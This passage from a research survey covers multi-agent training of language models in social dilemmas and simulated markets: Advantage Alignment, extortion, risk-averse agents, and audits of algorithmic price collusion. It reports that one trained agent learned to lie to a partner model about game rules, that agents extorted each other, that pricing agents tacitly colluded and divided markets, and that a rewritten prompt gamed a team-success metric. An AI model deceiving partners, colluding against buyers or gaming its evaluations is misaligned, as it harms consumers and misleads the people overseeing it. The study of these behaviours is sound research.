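If the partner in the earlier prisoner's dilemma ($T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$) cooperates half the time whatever the learner does, the learner averages 1.5 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Training therefore makes defection more likely.

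A partner can reverse this, but only if it reciprocates strongly. Cooperating breaks even when the partner is about 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects. This assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and a learner that chooses at random in the next round, and it ignores all rounds after that. Tran and Yu's pricing model faced such a partner, a scripted rival that copied its last price. In self-play, the partner also drifts toward defection, so the learner has less and less future cooperation to lose by defecting.

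Researchers have seen this drift in small networks since the 1990s. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about fairness and reciprocity, and might start out fair and reciprocal enough for training to reward cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three two-player games with a multi-agent version of GRPO. Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of the models started with payoffs above the level for mutual defection and then fell to it.

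The researchers saw no difference when they made the length of the games random, so the known last round of the ten-round games probably doesn't explain the defection by itself. At a discount of 0.9, lasting cooperation is an equilibrium of the random-length game, but the learners didn't reach it. The models were small (about 4 to 8 billion weights), so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

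### Advantage Alignment

One remedy is to train an agent to account for how its behavior changes what its partner learns. An early method, LOLA, calculated the partner's next weight update and how the agent's actions would alter it. Small networks trained with LOLA learned tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. But the computation required grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes LOLA impractical for language models.

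*Advantage Alignment*, which an overlapping group of researchers had developed for small networks, avoids that calculation. It assumes only that the partner is more likely to choose an action the more it expects to earn from it. If the partner's last move helped the agent, the agent can make that move more attractive by responding with something good for the partner. If the move was harmful, a response that costs the partner something makes it less attractive. The method builds this into the credit that agent 1 gets for its reply in round $t$:

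$$C_t^1 = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\,A_t^2 \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1.$$

$A_t^1$ is agent 1's ordinary advantage, and $A_t^2$ is its partner's advantage in the same round. The sum is over agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones, so it is positive if agent 1 has been doing well lately. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term, and $\beta=0$ gives ordinary training.

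Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +3 for its partner, while defecting has the opposite effects. In the only earlier round, agent 1's advantage was either +2 or −2. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the credits are as follows.

| Earlier round | Reply now | Ordinary credit | Credit with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| went well (+2) | cooperate | −1 | +1.43 |
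| went well (+2) | defect | +1 | −1.43 |
| went badly (−2) | cooperate | −1 | −3.43 |
| went badly (−2) | defect | +1 | +3.43 |

Ordinary training favors defection after both good and bad rounds, while Advantage Alignment favors cooperation after a good round and defection after a bad one. The model can learn to tell the two situations apart because the prompt contains the game's history.

The product of advantages also creates a loophole, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. When $\beta$ was too large, agents learned to increase the extra term by making their own advantages negative. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest $\beta$ that reliably prevented greedy play in each game.

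A more basic limitation is that the formula requires the partner's advantages, and hence its rewards, during training. A developer who trains both agents has access to these, but a firm training its agent against a real competitor would not. After training, the agent needs only its own observations.

### Trust-and-Split

The three games get progressively harder. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt labels the actions A and B and never names the game. In the second game, two agents divide hats, books and balls without communicating, and the value of each item to each agent is public. The third, *Trust-and-Split*, hides the values and lets the agents talk.

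In each round of Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. An agent holding rock can't tell whether it has won until it learns whether the other holds paper or scissors, so each sends a message. Both then state how many coins they want, and if the claims add up to more than ten, the program scales them down in proportion. Afterwards it reveals the hands and claims, which exposes any lie.

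The best joint strategy is to report hands honestly and let the winner take all ten coins. The winner then gets 100 points and the loser gets none, and since each player wins equally often, both average 50. If both always claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to the winner and 5 to the loser, for an average of 27.5. The models trained with ordinary GRPO settled on always claiming all ten coins, even though they usually told each other the truth about their hands.

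For comparison, Piche and colleagues trained another set of agents on the sum of both agents' rewards. The table shows the points per round for different pairs of agents, averaged over eight training runs. All the agents are based on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

| Pair in Trust-and-Split | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| two agents trained on the summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
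| two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| summed reward against greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment against greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment against summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the summed reward cooperate almost perfectly with each other, but they are generous unconditionally, and greedy partners exploit this. Against greedy agents, they earned 17.5. They would have averaged at least 25 by claiming every coin when they held the winning hand, so they must often have given up coins that were worth more to them.

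The Advantage Alignment agents do less well with each other, but a greedy partner gains little from them. In one game, an agent claimed more after its partner had been greedy and resumed cooperating when the partner did. But the agents also earned more than their generous partners, with a larger gap in the game with hats, books and balls (134 points to 102.7).

The average of 41.6 also combines two different outcomes, because two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum. A developer who trains only one model therefore takes a considerable risk of getting a greedy one. The method also failed on a second model family, Olmo3 7B. With the settings chosen for Qwen, all three runs began producing malformed text after about 400 training steps.

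Removing the extra term from the formula led to greedy play in every run. Half the training partners were older versions of the agent, and removing them also made play greedy in the second game. In Trust-and-Split, agents barely improved unless the program compared games with the same hands. Telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two games about dividing things.

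A more demanding test of robustness is to train a new agent to beat a fixed partner. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger off-the-shelf model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent began to outperform it after about 50 training steps. The agent had learned to deceive its partner by claiming, once both hands were known, that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. An agent trained against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, learned the same trick in the only run. New agents trained against fixed Advantage Alignment agents found no profitable trick and learned to cooperate.

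The greedy agents were honest in self-play but lied to GPT-OSS-120B, even though the reward was the same in both cases. Lying increased their reward only when the partner believed the lie and acted on it. More reasoning might have protected GPT-OSS-120B. In one such exchange, its written reasoning dealt with arithmetic and didn't consider whether its partner was lying.

### Varied partners and mutual extortion

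Advantage Alignment changes the learning rule, while the Google study *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* kept ordinary reinforcement learning and changed the agents' partners. Its agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, half against another learner and half against scripted players. Five randomly chosen probabilities defined each scripted player, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had.

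Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner or if they knew from the start who their partner was. Two different learning algorithms led to cooperation.

The explanation has three steps, which the researchers tested separately. An agent that meets many kinds of partner learns to work out how the current one behaves and adjust within the game. This makes it vulnerable to *extortion*, a strategy that leaves the partner better off cooperating but keeps most of the gain for the extorter. For example, an extorter might cooperate in seven rounds out of eleven as long as its partner always cooperates, and stop if the partner stops. The partner then averages 1.9 points per round, more than the 1 point from mutual defection, while the extorter averages 3.7. When the researchers froze an adaptable agent and trained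 a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When they then paired two extorters, each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within games and then, through training, from one game to the next.

This account also explains why knowing the partner's identity undermined cooperation. An agent that knows its partner in advance doesn't need to adapt to what the partner does, so an extorter has nothing to exploit.

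The agents in this work were small sequence models, which predict the next item in a series, rather than language models, and they could only cooperate or defect. The researchers expect the result to carry over to large models because those also adapt to their prompts and train on varied material. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) provides some support for one step in language models. In several games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, its agents steered partners, who were also learning, toward outcomes that favored the steering agent. In a coordination game and a modified prisoner's dilemma, the same method led to outcomes that benefited both agents.

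Varied partners don't always make a model cooperate. When Piche and colleagues removed the Advantage Alignment term but kept older versions of the model as partners, all runs still became greedy. Older copies of one model may be too similar for it to learn to adapt. Mixing scripted players into a language model's training would be a fairly easy way to test the Google explanation.

### Partners that might stop working

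Cooperation can also fail between agents that share a goal, if each would rather leave the effort to the other. Suppose two agents each receive 1 point if at least one of them works, but an agent that works loses 0.4 points. If one always works, the other does best by doing nothing. Such a pair can score well in training, but if the idle agents from two different pairs are put together, neither will do the work.

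To prevent this, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, train agents to distrust their partners a little. They replace the agent's expected payoff $U_i$ with

$$U_i^{\tau}(x_i,x_{-i}) = \inf_{p}\Big[\,U_i(x_i,p)+\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,x_{-i})\Big].$$

Here $x_i$ is the agent's own policy and $x_{-i}$ is its partner's. An imaginary adversary replaces the partner's policy with $p$, chosen to hurt the agent, subject to a penalty that grows with the difference between $p$ and the real policy (the KL term). When $\tau$ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that $p$ stays close to the real policy, and the agent plans for the partner it actually has. As $\tau$ grows, the penalty weakens and the agent plans for a more harmful partner.

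If the partner works 90% of the time, idling earns 0.9 on average and working always earns 0.6, so an ordinary agent idles. At $\tau=1$, the adjusted value of idling is 0.84, still above 0.6. At $\tau=10$, it drops to 0.23, so the agent works. Qu and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-player games of this kind, enough risk aversion rules out any equilibrium in which one agent bears much more of the burden than the other.

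They put this into practice by training an adversary alongside each agent. In a simulated kitchen where agents lose points for moving, one agent idled in all 30 runs with ordinary training. With the new method, both agents worked, and they scored higher with unfamiliar partners. In a game of tag, agents trained with the method performed slightly worse with familiar partners.

In a small test with language models, pairs of Qwen models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights debated school mathematics problems. For pairs that had not trained together, the new method raised the share of problems that both models answered correctly from 71.0% to 84.8% in one pair and by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in the other five. With an untrained Llama model as the partner, the Qwen models' own accuracy rose by 1.7 to 8.5 points. The debaters had no reason to exploit each other, so these gains show resistance to a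 partner's mistakes rather than to exploitation.

Distrust would not help in a single-round prisoner's dilemma either, because even after the adjustment, defecting earns more than cooperating. The method suits tasks where an agent's own effort can make up for a partner's absence.

### What carries over from one game to another

Training on games can improve a model's skills at other tasks. In *SPIRAL*, self-play on zero-sum games improved general reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues' models applied what they learned in tic-tac-toe to Connect Four. It is harder to tell whether a willingness to cooperate transfers, because a model can learn several different lessons from the same game.

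In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) trained 49 small language models on examples of Nash equilibrium play from 15 games, one game at a time, and tested each on the other 14. The combination of training game and test game explained 77.1% of the variation in how well training transferred, while the choice of model explained only 2.8%. Training on the prisoner's dilemma transferred strongly to two other games in which the selfish action is always best, but not to Harmony, where cooperating is always best. The models seem to have learned to pick the selfish action rather than to work out which action has the higher payoff.

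Training on some games, including Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way, seemed to prepare models well for almost any other game. The scoring may partly explain this. The target in those training games is a mixture of both actions, and a model that has learned to split its choices is never badly wrong.

These results are a reason for caution about *GIFT* (2026), which trains language models toward equilibrium play in simple games as practice in strategic reasoning. One of the games is the single-round prisoner's dilemma, where equilibrium play means defecting. Developers who use such exercises should check whether the models become more selfish in other games.

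A group can also improve its results without learning to cooperate. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which an agent can either collect a small reward or pay to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe and post a warning. After an automatic method rewrote the prompts of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but agents paid to check in only 0.3% of cases, down from 51.1%. The most attractive option in the game was always the unsafe one, and the new prompt exploited this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when the least attractive option became the unsafe one. A researcher who looked only at team success would have wrongly concluded that cooperation had greatly improved.

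The names of the actions can also make results misleading. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated almost every time when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the payoffs changed. When the actions were called "Circle" and "Square", the models chose a mix of the two. Tests of transfer therefore need neutral labels, like the A and B that Piche and colleagues used.

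General-purpose training affects cooperation too. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small models at three stages: after pretraining on text, after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas. Showing the models the last forty rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point after pretraining, 8 after fine-tuning and 11 after the final stage.

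When shown forty past rounds of a three-player prisoner's dilemma, pretrained models cooperated about 54% of the time and the final versions about 10%. But the pretrained models' rate hardly changed when the benefit of helping fell by more than half, which suggests they were choosing nearly at random rather than cooperating deliberately. A model that chooses nearly at random won't respond much to a longer history either. Some of the apparent loss of cooperation may therefore come from models learning to respond to the game.

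### A cooperative disposition in a new setting

The largest transfer of cooperation comes from imitation, not reinforcement learning. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on cooperative arguments that a larger model had written while playing the Red-Black Game. The game is a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, whose members debate and then vote on their team's move. In scenarios that the training had not covered, teams cooperated in 24.8% of rounds with no trained members, 62.2% with one and 95.6% with five. Teams with five members fine-tuned on general reasoning cooperated in only 31% of rounds, so the increase depended on the content of the training.

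The researchers then placed the model in Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive and can break a trade agreement after making it. All agents had instructions to exploit others. In the trained population, 91.5% of encounters ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6% in the unmodified population. Old age caused 13% of deaths in the unmodified population and 85% in the trained one, where starvation caused the rest. In a common-fund game, unmodified agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 to 73.4 as the number of trained companions grew from zero to four.

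The effect of prosocial training varies by model. In *Social Priors* (2026), it raised the amount an OLMo model sent to an unfamiliar person in a trust game from \$2.3 to \$3.4, and antisocial training lowered it to \$1.1. But a Qwen model sent more after either kind of training.

Hsing and colleagues' model is also closer to the generous agents in Trust-and-Split than to the reciprocal ones. They kept only training examples whose reasoning supported cooperating whatever the other team did, and removed those with reasoning based on retaliation. In the Red-Black Game, a team loses 6 points if it cooperates while the other defects, and 3 if both defect. Three of the ten rounds count three, five and ten times as much. Against a team that always defects, a team that always cooperates ends at −150 points, while one that cooperates once and then defects ends at −78.

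In the main Sugarscape comparison, trained agents met only other trained agents, so it did not seriously test their willingness to trade. Later runs mixed them with neutral agents, and 76–83% of encounters between the two kinds ended in a trade. Placing the trained agents among unmodified agents instructed to exploit others, and comparing what each side earns, would show whether the trained agents' cooperation can survive exploitation.

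## Training models in simulated markets

The games in the last section had no outsiders, so cooperation harmed nobody. In a market, sellers that cooperate take money from buyers, so a model that learns to cooperate with its competitors may be learning to overcharge. Two studies from 2026 trained language models as sellers. *Agent Bazaar* starts with firms that ruin each other by undercutting, and trains a model to hold its price. Tran and Yu have the opposite concern, that models overcharge customers, and test what kind of behavior keeps prices high.

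### Price wars and bankruptcies

The five-firm market described earlier was a simplified version of the price-war market in *Agent Bazaar*, where each buyer goes to the cheapest firm it can see and bankrupt firms leave permanently. The table shows the results when one off-the-shelf model ran all five firms for 365 days and each buyer compared three of them.

| Model running the firms | Share of firms bankrupt | Final price (unit cost = 1) |
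|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.94 |

In the Gemini and GPT markets, firms undercut each other until most had closed, and the survivors then charged more than three times the unit cost. Sonnet's firms settled on a price that kept all five in business.

These rates come from three runs per model, with a total of 15 firms for each model. Thirteen firms went bankrupt with Gemini, 10 with GPT and none with Sonnet. Firms in the same run affect each other, so the effective sample size for each model is closer to three than to 15. That is probably enough to distinguish Sonnet from Gemini, but not Gemini from GPT.

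The daily 5% tax on cash makes it hard for firms to save for a bad spell. If all five charge 2.00, each firm's cash shrinks to 80 coins, at which point the daily tax equals the 4 coins it earns in a day. A firm with 80 coins that loses every customer to a cheaper rival closes on the 22nd day. A firm can therefore close whether or not it matches a rival's price cut.

*Agent Bazaar* first tried to stop the price wars with a prompt that told some firms never to sell below cost or follow rivals' price cuts. When each buyer saw only one firm, three of these "stabilizing" firms brought the bankruptcy rate to between 0.13 and 0.20 with every model. When buyers compared three firms, Gemini needed five stabilizing firms to reach 0.07, while GPT's rate was above 0.80 with three, higher than with none. When buyers saw all five prices, more than 65% of firms closed even when all five had the instruction.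 This is probably because the firms chose different prices, so the cheapest one sold to every buyer while the others held their prices until they ran out of cash.

### Training a firm to hold its price

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model against fixed copies of itself. During training, the share of firms that survived an episode rose from 21% to 87%, and the average price settled near 2.00. Ordinary competitors, which were not told to hold their prices, survived 68% of the time, up from 0%.

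*Agent Bazaar* attributes this to a price floor that stops the undercutting. But firms that hold their price also lose customers to cheaper competitors. Suppose three trained firms charge 2.00, two competitors charge slightly less, and each buyer compares three of the five firms, chosen at random. Only one buyer in ten will see just the trained firms and buy from them.

Trained firms can afford this because training episodes last only 32 days. With the market's standard settings, a firm that neither buys nor sells has about 65 of its 500 coins left at the end, and would not go bankrupt until day 51. Firms that closed during training must therefore have lost money by trading, and a model could improve its survival rate a good deal just by ordering less stock. The reported figures don't separate the effect of ordering less from that of better pricing.

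The headline result is a rise in the model's "Economic Alignment Score" from 0.47 to 0.79. The score combines results from the price-war market with results from a second market, for used cars:

$$\text{EAS} = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big[(1-\hat b)(1-\hat\sigma) + \hat d\,(1-\hat\Phi) + \hat m + \hat p\Big].$$

Here $\hat b$ is the bankruptcy rate, $\hat\sigma$ the volatility of prices, $\hat d$ the rate at which buyers detect fraud, $\hat\Phi$ the rate at which they buy from a fraudster anyway, $\hat m$ the market's survival rate and $\hat p$ profit. The trained model ranked first of 20, ahead of Hermes 3 with 405 billion weights (0.72), Sonnet 4.6 (0.60) and GPT 5.4 (0.38). Size predicted rank poorly, since a Mistral model with 7 billion weights (0.57) outscored a Gemma model with 27 billion (0.35).

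Each component of the score is relative to the best model in the comparison, so adding a new model could change every model's score. Only the trained model had practiced in the two markets used for scoring. The ranking therefore shows that training works for these markets, but it is weak evidence of how the models would compare in a third.

A more serious problem is that no part of the formula falls when buyers pay more. The welfare term, $\hat m$, measures whether the market survives. Five firms that fixed their price at 3.00 and never went bankrupt would do better on stability, survival and profit than five that competed it down to 1.40. The trained model's price of about 2.00 is lower than the survivors of a price war charged, so buyers are better off than after a crash. But it is well above the 1.33 at which five firms sharing the buyers cover their costs. *Agent Bazaar* did not directly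 test how the model would react to a rival's price cut, which is what determines whether it learned stability or something closer to a cartel.

### One fraudster behind many names

The used-car market is a version of the lemons problem described earlier, in which sellers can also reset their reputations. Twelve sellers and twelve buyers trade for 50 rounds. Cars come in four grades worth between \$5,000 and \$50,000, and only the seller knows a car's grade. One fraudster runs several of the seller accounts, writes in a different style for each, and advertises cars of the lowest grade as better ones. A buyer who pays \$45,000 for one of these lowest-grade cars loses \$40,000.

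After each purchase, the buyer can vote the seller up or down, and a seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes. When an account's reputation falls below 0.3, the fraudster abandons it and opens a new one, which starts at 0.8.

Off-the-shelf buyers already avoided most of the fraud. With three fraudulent accounts out of twelve, the fraudster took less than 5% of sales revenue, and with nine it took 10–17%. Buyers also became more reluctant to trade at all, and bids fell from about ten per round to six. When the fraudster ran six accounts, a prompt telling Gemini buyers to compare each price with the usual range for the advertised grade cut the fraudster's share by roughly another 30%.

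Training changed the fraud detection rate little. It rose from 88% to 92%, but it had varied between 87% and 95% during the training run, so the gain could be noise. The task also became harder as the number of fraudulent accounts grew from three to about seven, so the change in the rate may understate the model's improvement. A buyer can detect every fraud by distrusting everyone, so it also matters how often the model bought from honest sellers, and it did so at a rate of only 17–33%. This rate is low partly because a buyer sees up to five listings and can buy only one car per round, but it is also consistent with a model that has mainly learned to be cautious.

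### High prices that nobody asked for

The idea that language models might overcharge comes mainly from an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two GPT-4 agents each set a price for 300 periods. They saw both firms' past prices and their own sales, wrote plans for their next turn, and couldn't communicate except through prices. With a unit cost of 1, firm $i$ sells

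$$q_i = 100\cdot\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

units. The two products differ, so some customers stay with a firm that charges more, and the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. In a single period, the Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47. The price that maximizes the firms' joint profit, which a monopolist would charge, is about 1.93.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In both, they told the agent to pursue long-run profit. In the first, they also told it to avoid anything that undermines profitability, while in the second they encouraged risky experiments and noted that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices above the Nash level. With the first, profits came close to a monopolist's, although neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation.

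To find out why, the researchers reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 0.04 on average, roughly 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. What the agents write about price wars therefore affects their prices slightly.

They also found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, as it would if the agents rewarded high prices and punished low ones. This evidence is weaker because, as with the fruit stalls, a firm that cares only about its current profit also lowers its price after a rival's cut. Tran and Yu calculate that such a firm in this market lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 coins for every coin its rival cuts. When they told the model gpt-oss-20b to maximize only its current profit, which gave it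 no reason to punish, its prices still followed its rival's.

High prices alone aren't strong evidence of collusion either, because models may miss the competitive price for other reasons. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a classic experiment in which human traders reliably find the competitive price. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers made and accepted offers over five rounds, and the competitive price was \$2.00. In the last round, the average price was \$2.13 with GPT-5.4 mini, \$2.24 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and \$1.82 with GPT-5.4. Collusion among sellers can't explain a price below \$2.00. Bad bargaining is a more likely explanation, because GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers one cent at a time until the round ended without a deal.

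### Why some markets crash and others stay expensive

In *Agent Bazaar*, the Gemini and GPT firms cut prices until they went bankrupt, while the sellers in Fish and colleagues' market kept prices high. Much of the difference probably comes from how many customers a price cut wins. The table compares five *Agent Bazaar* firms that all charge 2.00, in the version where buyers see every price, with two of Fish and colleagues' firms that charge the monopoly price.

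| | *Agent Bazaar* | Fish and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units each firm sells at the shared price | 6 | 36.5 |
| Units a firm sells after cutting its price by 0.01 | 30 | 37.4 |
| Its daily profit before and after a 10% cut | 4 → 22 | 33.7 → 40.6 |
| A rival's profit before and after that cut | 4 → −2 or less | 33.7 → 23.7 |

A price cut of one cent takes the whole market in *Agent Bazaar*, but it wins only about one extra sale in Fish and colleagues' market, where even a 10% cut leaves the rival with a healthy profit. Unlike those in *Agent Bazaar*, Fish and colleagues' firms can't go bankrupt and don't have to buy stock before they know whether it will sell. There are also only two of them, and each sees 100 periods of history instead of three days.

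The model matters too, since Sonnet's firms avoided the price war under the same rules that ruined the other models' firms. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributes. Running one model in both markets and changing one rule at a time would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

### Forcing a price cut

An enforced cartel depends on what would happen if a firm undercut the others. If nobody ever does, the price record can't show it. Tran and Yu therefore create the situation artificially, in what they call an audit:

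1. Run the market until prices have settled, then copy it, including each agent's history and notes and the random numbers that will determine future replies.
2. In the copy, override one agent's choice for a single period and cut its price, usually by 10%.
3. Let both versions continue, and compare what the other agent does in each.

Suppose both firms charge 2.00 and the audit cuts one firm's price to 1.80. If the rival charges 1.80 in the next period of the altered version and 2.00 in the unaltered version, it has matched the full cut, and its response is 1. A firm that only maximizes current profit should have a response near 0.4. Tran and Yu call the rival's behavior enforcement when its response is clearly larger than that and the firm that cut its price ends up with less money than if it hadn't.

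To check the method, they instructed models to punish undercutting, and the audit detected it. They also compared a market with an identical copy. Agents running on local models gave the same answer in both versions 94–98% of the time. For models available only through OpenAI's service, the figure was 23–45%, so the results for those models are noisier.

A second market shows why the comparison is necessary. Two traders privately learn what an asset is worth and place orders for it, and large orders move the price against them. Their combined profit is highest when both place smaller orders. A small model trained in self-play learned to set its order size equal to the number it was shown as the asset's value. This strategy earned about as much as a cartel would when others traded heavily, but looked far more aggressive than competition when they traded less. The trained model placed the same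 orders when it was the only informed trader and had nobody to collude with.

### What different training rivals teach

For the main experiments, Tran and Yu trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights in the same pricing game that Fish and colleagues used. Before training, the model charged far more than a monopolist would and did not respond to its rival. They trained it against three kinds of rival, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table gives results from the first training run against each kind of rival. The last column shows how much a 10% price cut changes the total profit, over nine periods, of the firm that makes it, as a multiple of one period's profit at the Nash price.

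| Training rival | Price between copies | Profit relative to Nash | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a copy (self-play) | cost + 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| a script that repeats the model's last price | twice cost | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| a script that often undercuts | twice cost | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the model learned to add a fixed markup to its cost, close to the Nash markup of 0.47. It did not learn to adjust this markup to the scale of prices. When Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, the Nash markup rose to 4.73, but the model still added 0.50, and its profit fell to about a tenth of the Nash level.

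The second rival plays tit-for-tat, and the model learned to keep its price high against it. It did not learn to respond to price cuts, because this rival never cuts first. When two copies of the model meet, they charge twice their cost, slightly more than a monopolist would. Neither reacts if the other undercuts it, so any competitor could take their customers unopposed. All three training runs ended this way.

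The third rival charges the monopoly price but cuts it by 10–25% in about half of all periods. The model learned to match these cuts. Matching is immediately profitable because it keeps customers from leaving and the rival soon raises its price again. The model was never rewarded for maintaining a cartel, but the same habit makes two copies of it enforce high prices between themselves, because each matches the other's cuts.

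The two models trained against scripts charge the same price and earn almost the same profit, so no measure of prices or profits can distinguish them. A statistical test of whether one firm's price follows the other's also fails, because the prices almost never change. If a new competitor undercut them, however, the model trained against the cheater would match the cuts, while the model trained against tit-for-tat would not resist.

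### How strong the enforcement is

Copies of the cheater-trained model enforced high prices in four of nine training runs, two of them narrowly. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war.

Enforcement was also weak where it occurred. A price of twice the cost is above the monopoly price, so both firms earn more if both cut their prices slightly. If they go from 2.00 to 1.90, each firm's profit rises from 33.3 to 33.7. Cuts of up to 5% were therefore profitable even when the rival matched them, and only large cuts were clearly unprofitable.

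In three runs, the copies kept prices high but took turns undercutting each other. Each charged what the other had charged in the previous period, so one firm was at 1.80 and the other at 2.00, and they swapped every period. The firm that started this earned 42.1 in one period and 23.7 in the next, compared with a steady 33.3. Over nine periods it had five good ones and four bad ones and came out ahead, but over the first eight it came out behind. Tran and Yu reasonably classify these runs as not enforced, but the difference between these runs and the other four is smaller than the count suggests.

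A price war, in which the model answers a cheat with a very low price, would have earned the model about 5% more than matching, because the scripted rival then stopped cheating for ten periods. No language model in the experiment discovered this strategy by itself. In each run, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Simple learning programs that try every price at random found it in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed thirty times as much experience.

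Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war and trained the model on the result. The model learned the strategy in all four runs, but in three it used the strategy only in situations like those where they had forced it, such as early in an episode. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened whatever these models already tended to try. Larger untrained models, with up to 32 billion weights, tried price wars no more often, so size alone may not change this tendency, but reasoning at length before answering might.

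### Do prompted models enforce high prices?

Tran and Yu audited nine off-the-shelf models in the pricing game, and only GPT-5.2 punished undercutting. With Fish and colleagues' first prompt, it matched a 10% price cut in full, but not when it was told to consider only the current period. However, prices were cartel-like in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level.

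Fish and colleagues, by contrast, report that their findings hold for GPT-5.2. The studies differ in length. Tran and Yu stopped after 100 periods, when prices in two sessions were still falling. Tran and Yu also did not test GPT-4, so it remains unclear whether an enforced cartel produced the original high prices. The models they did test often wrote about price wars in their notes but did not retaliate when they had a reason to during the audit.

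An audit of this kind needs a market that researchers can copy, which rules out most real markets. The audit also forces a cut for only one period, so it would miss an agent that tolerates a single cut but punishes repeated ones.

### Fines, damages and new competitors

If high prices come from habit, a rule against agreements may not help much, because the agents have made no agreement. Rules that change how profitable high prices are could still work. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared several remedies in Fish and colleagues' market, using DeepSeek-V3.1. The table gives prices on a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price.

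| Remedy | Prompt that stresses profitability | Prompt that mentions undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Damages deducted from profit | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The damages grow the longer a firm overcharges. The agents didn't know about the damages and saw only that high prices had become less profitable, so the remedy can't have worked by reminding them of the law. The third seller had the largest effect, even when measured against the lower Nash price for three sellers. But it also takes customers from the other two, so part of the effect is ordinary competition. Each figure is an average of seven runs with one model.

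Firms can also avoid competition by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several goods to produce, and divided the market without being told to. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with a system of penalties in a similar market with two firms and two goods. A program monitored market shares and output for signs of a division. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend it from the market. Firms could also earn back their good standing.

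The reasoning behind the penalties is the same as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Collusion stops being profitable when $pS \ge \Delta\pi$, where $\Delta\pi$ is what a firm gains from collusion per round, $p$ is the chance that the program reacts, and $S$ is the expected cost of the penalties. If the gain is 100 coins and the program has a 50% chance of reacting, the penalties must cost at least 200 coins.

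With 90 runs per condition, severe market division occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with penalties. Penalties reduced severe market division in all six combinations of models tested. If anything, the ban made GPT-5 Mini collude more.

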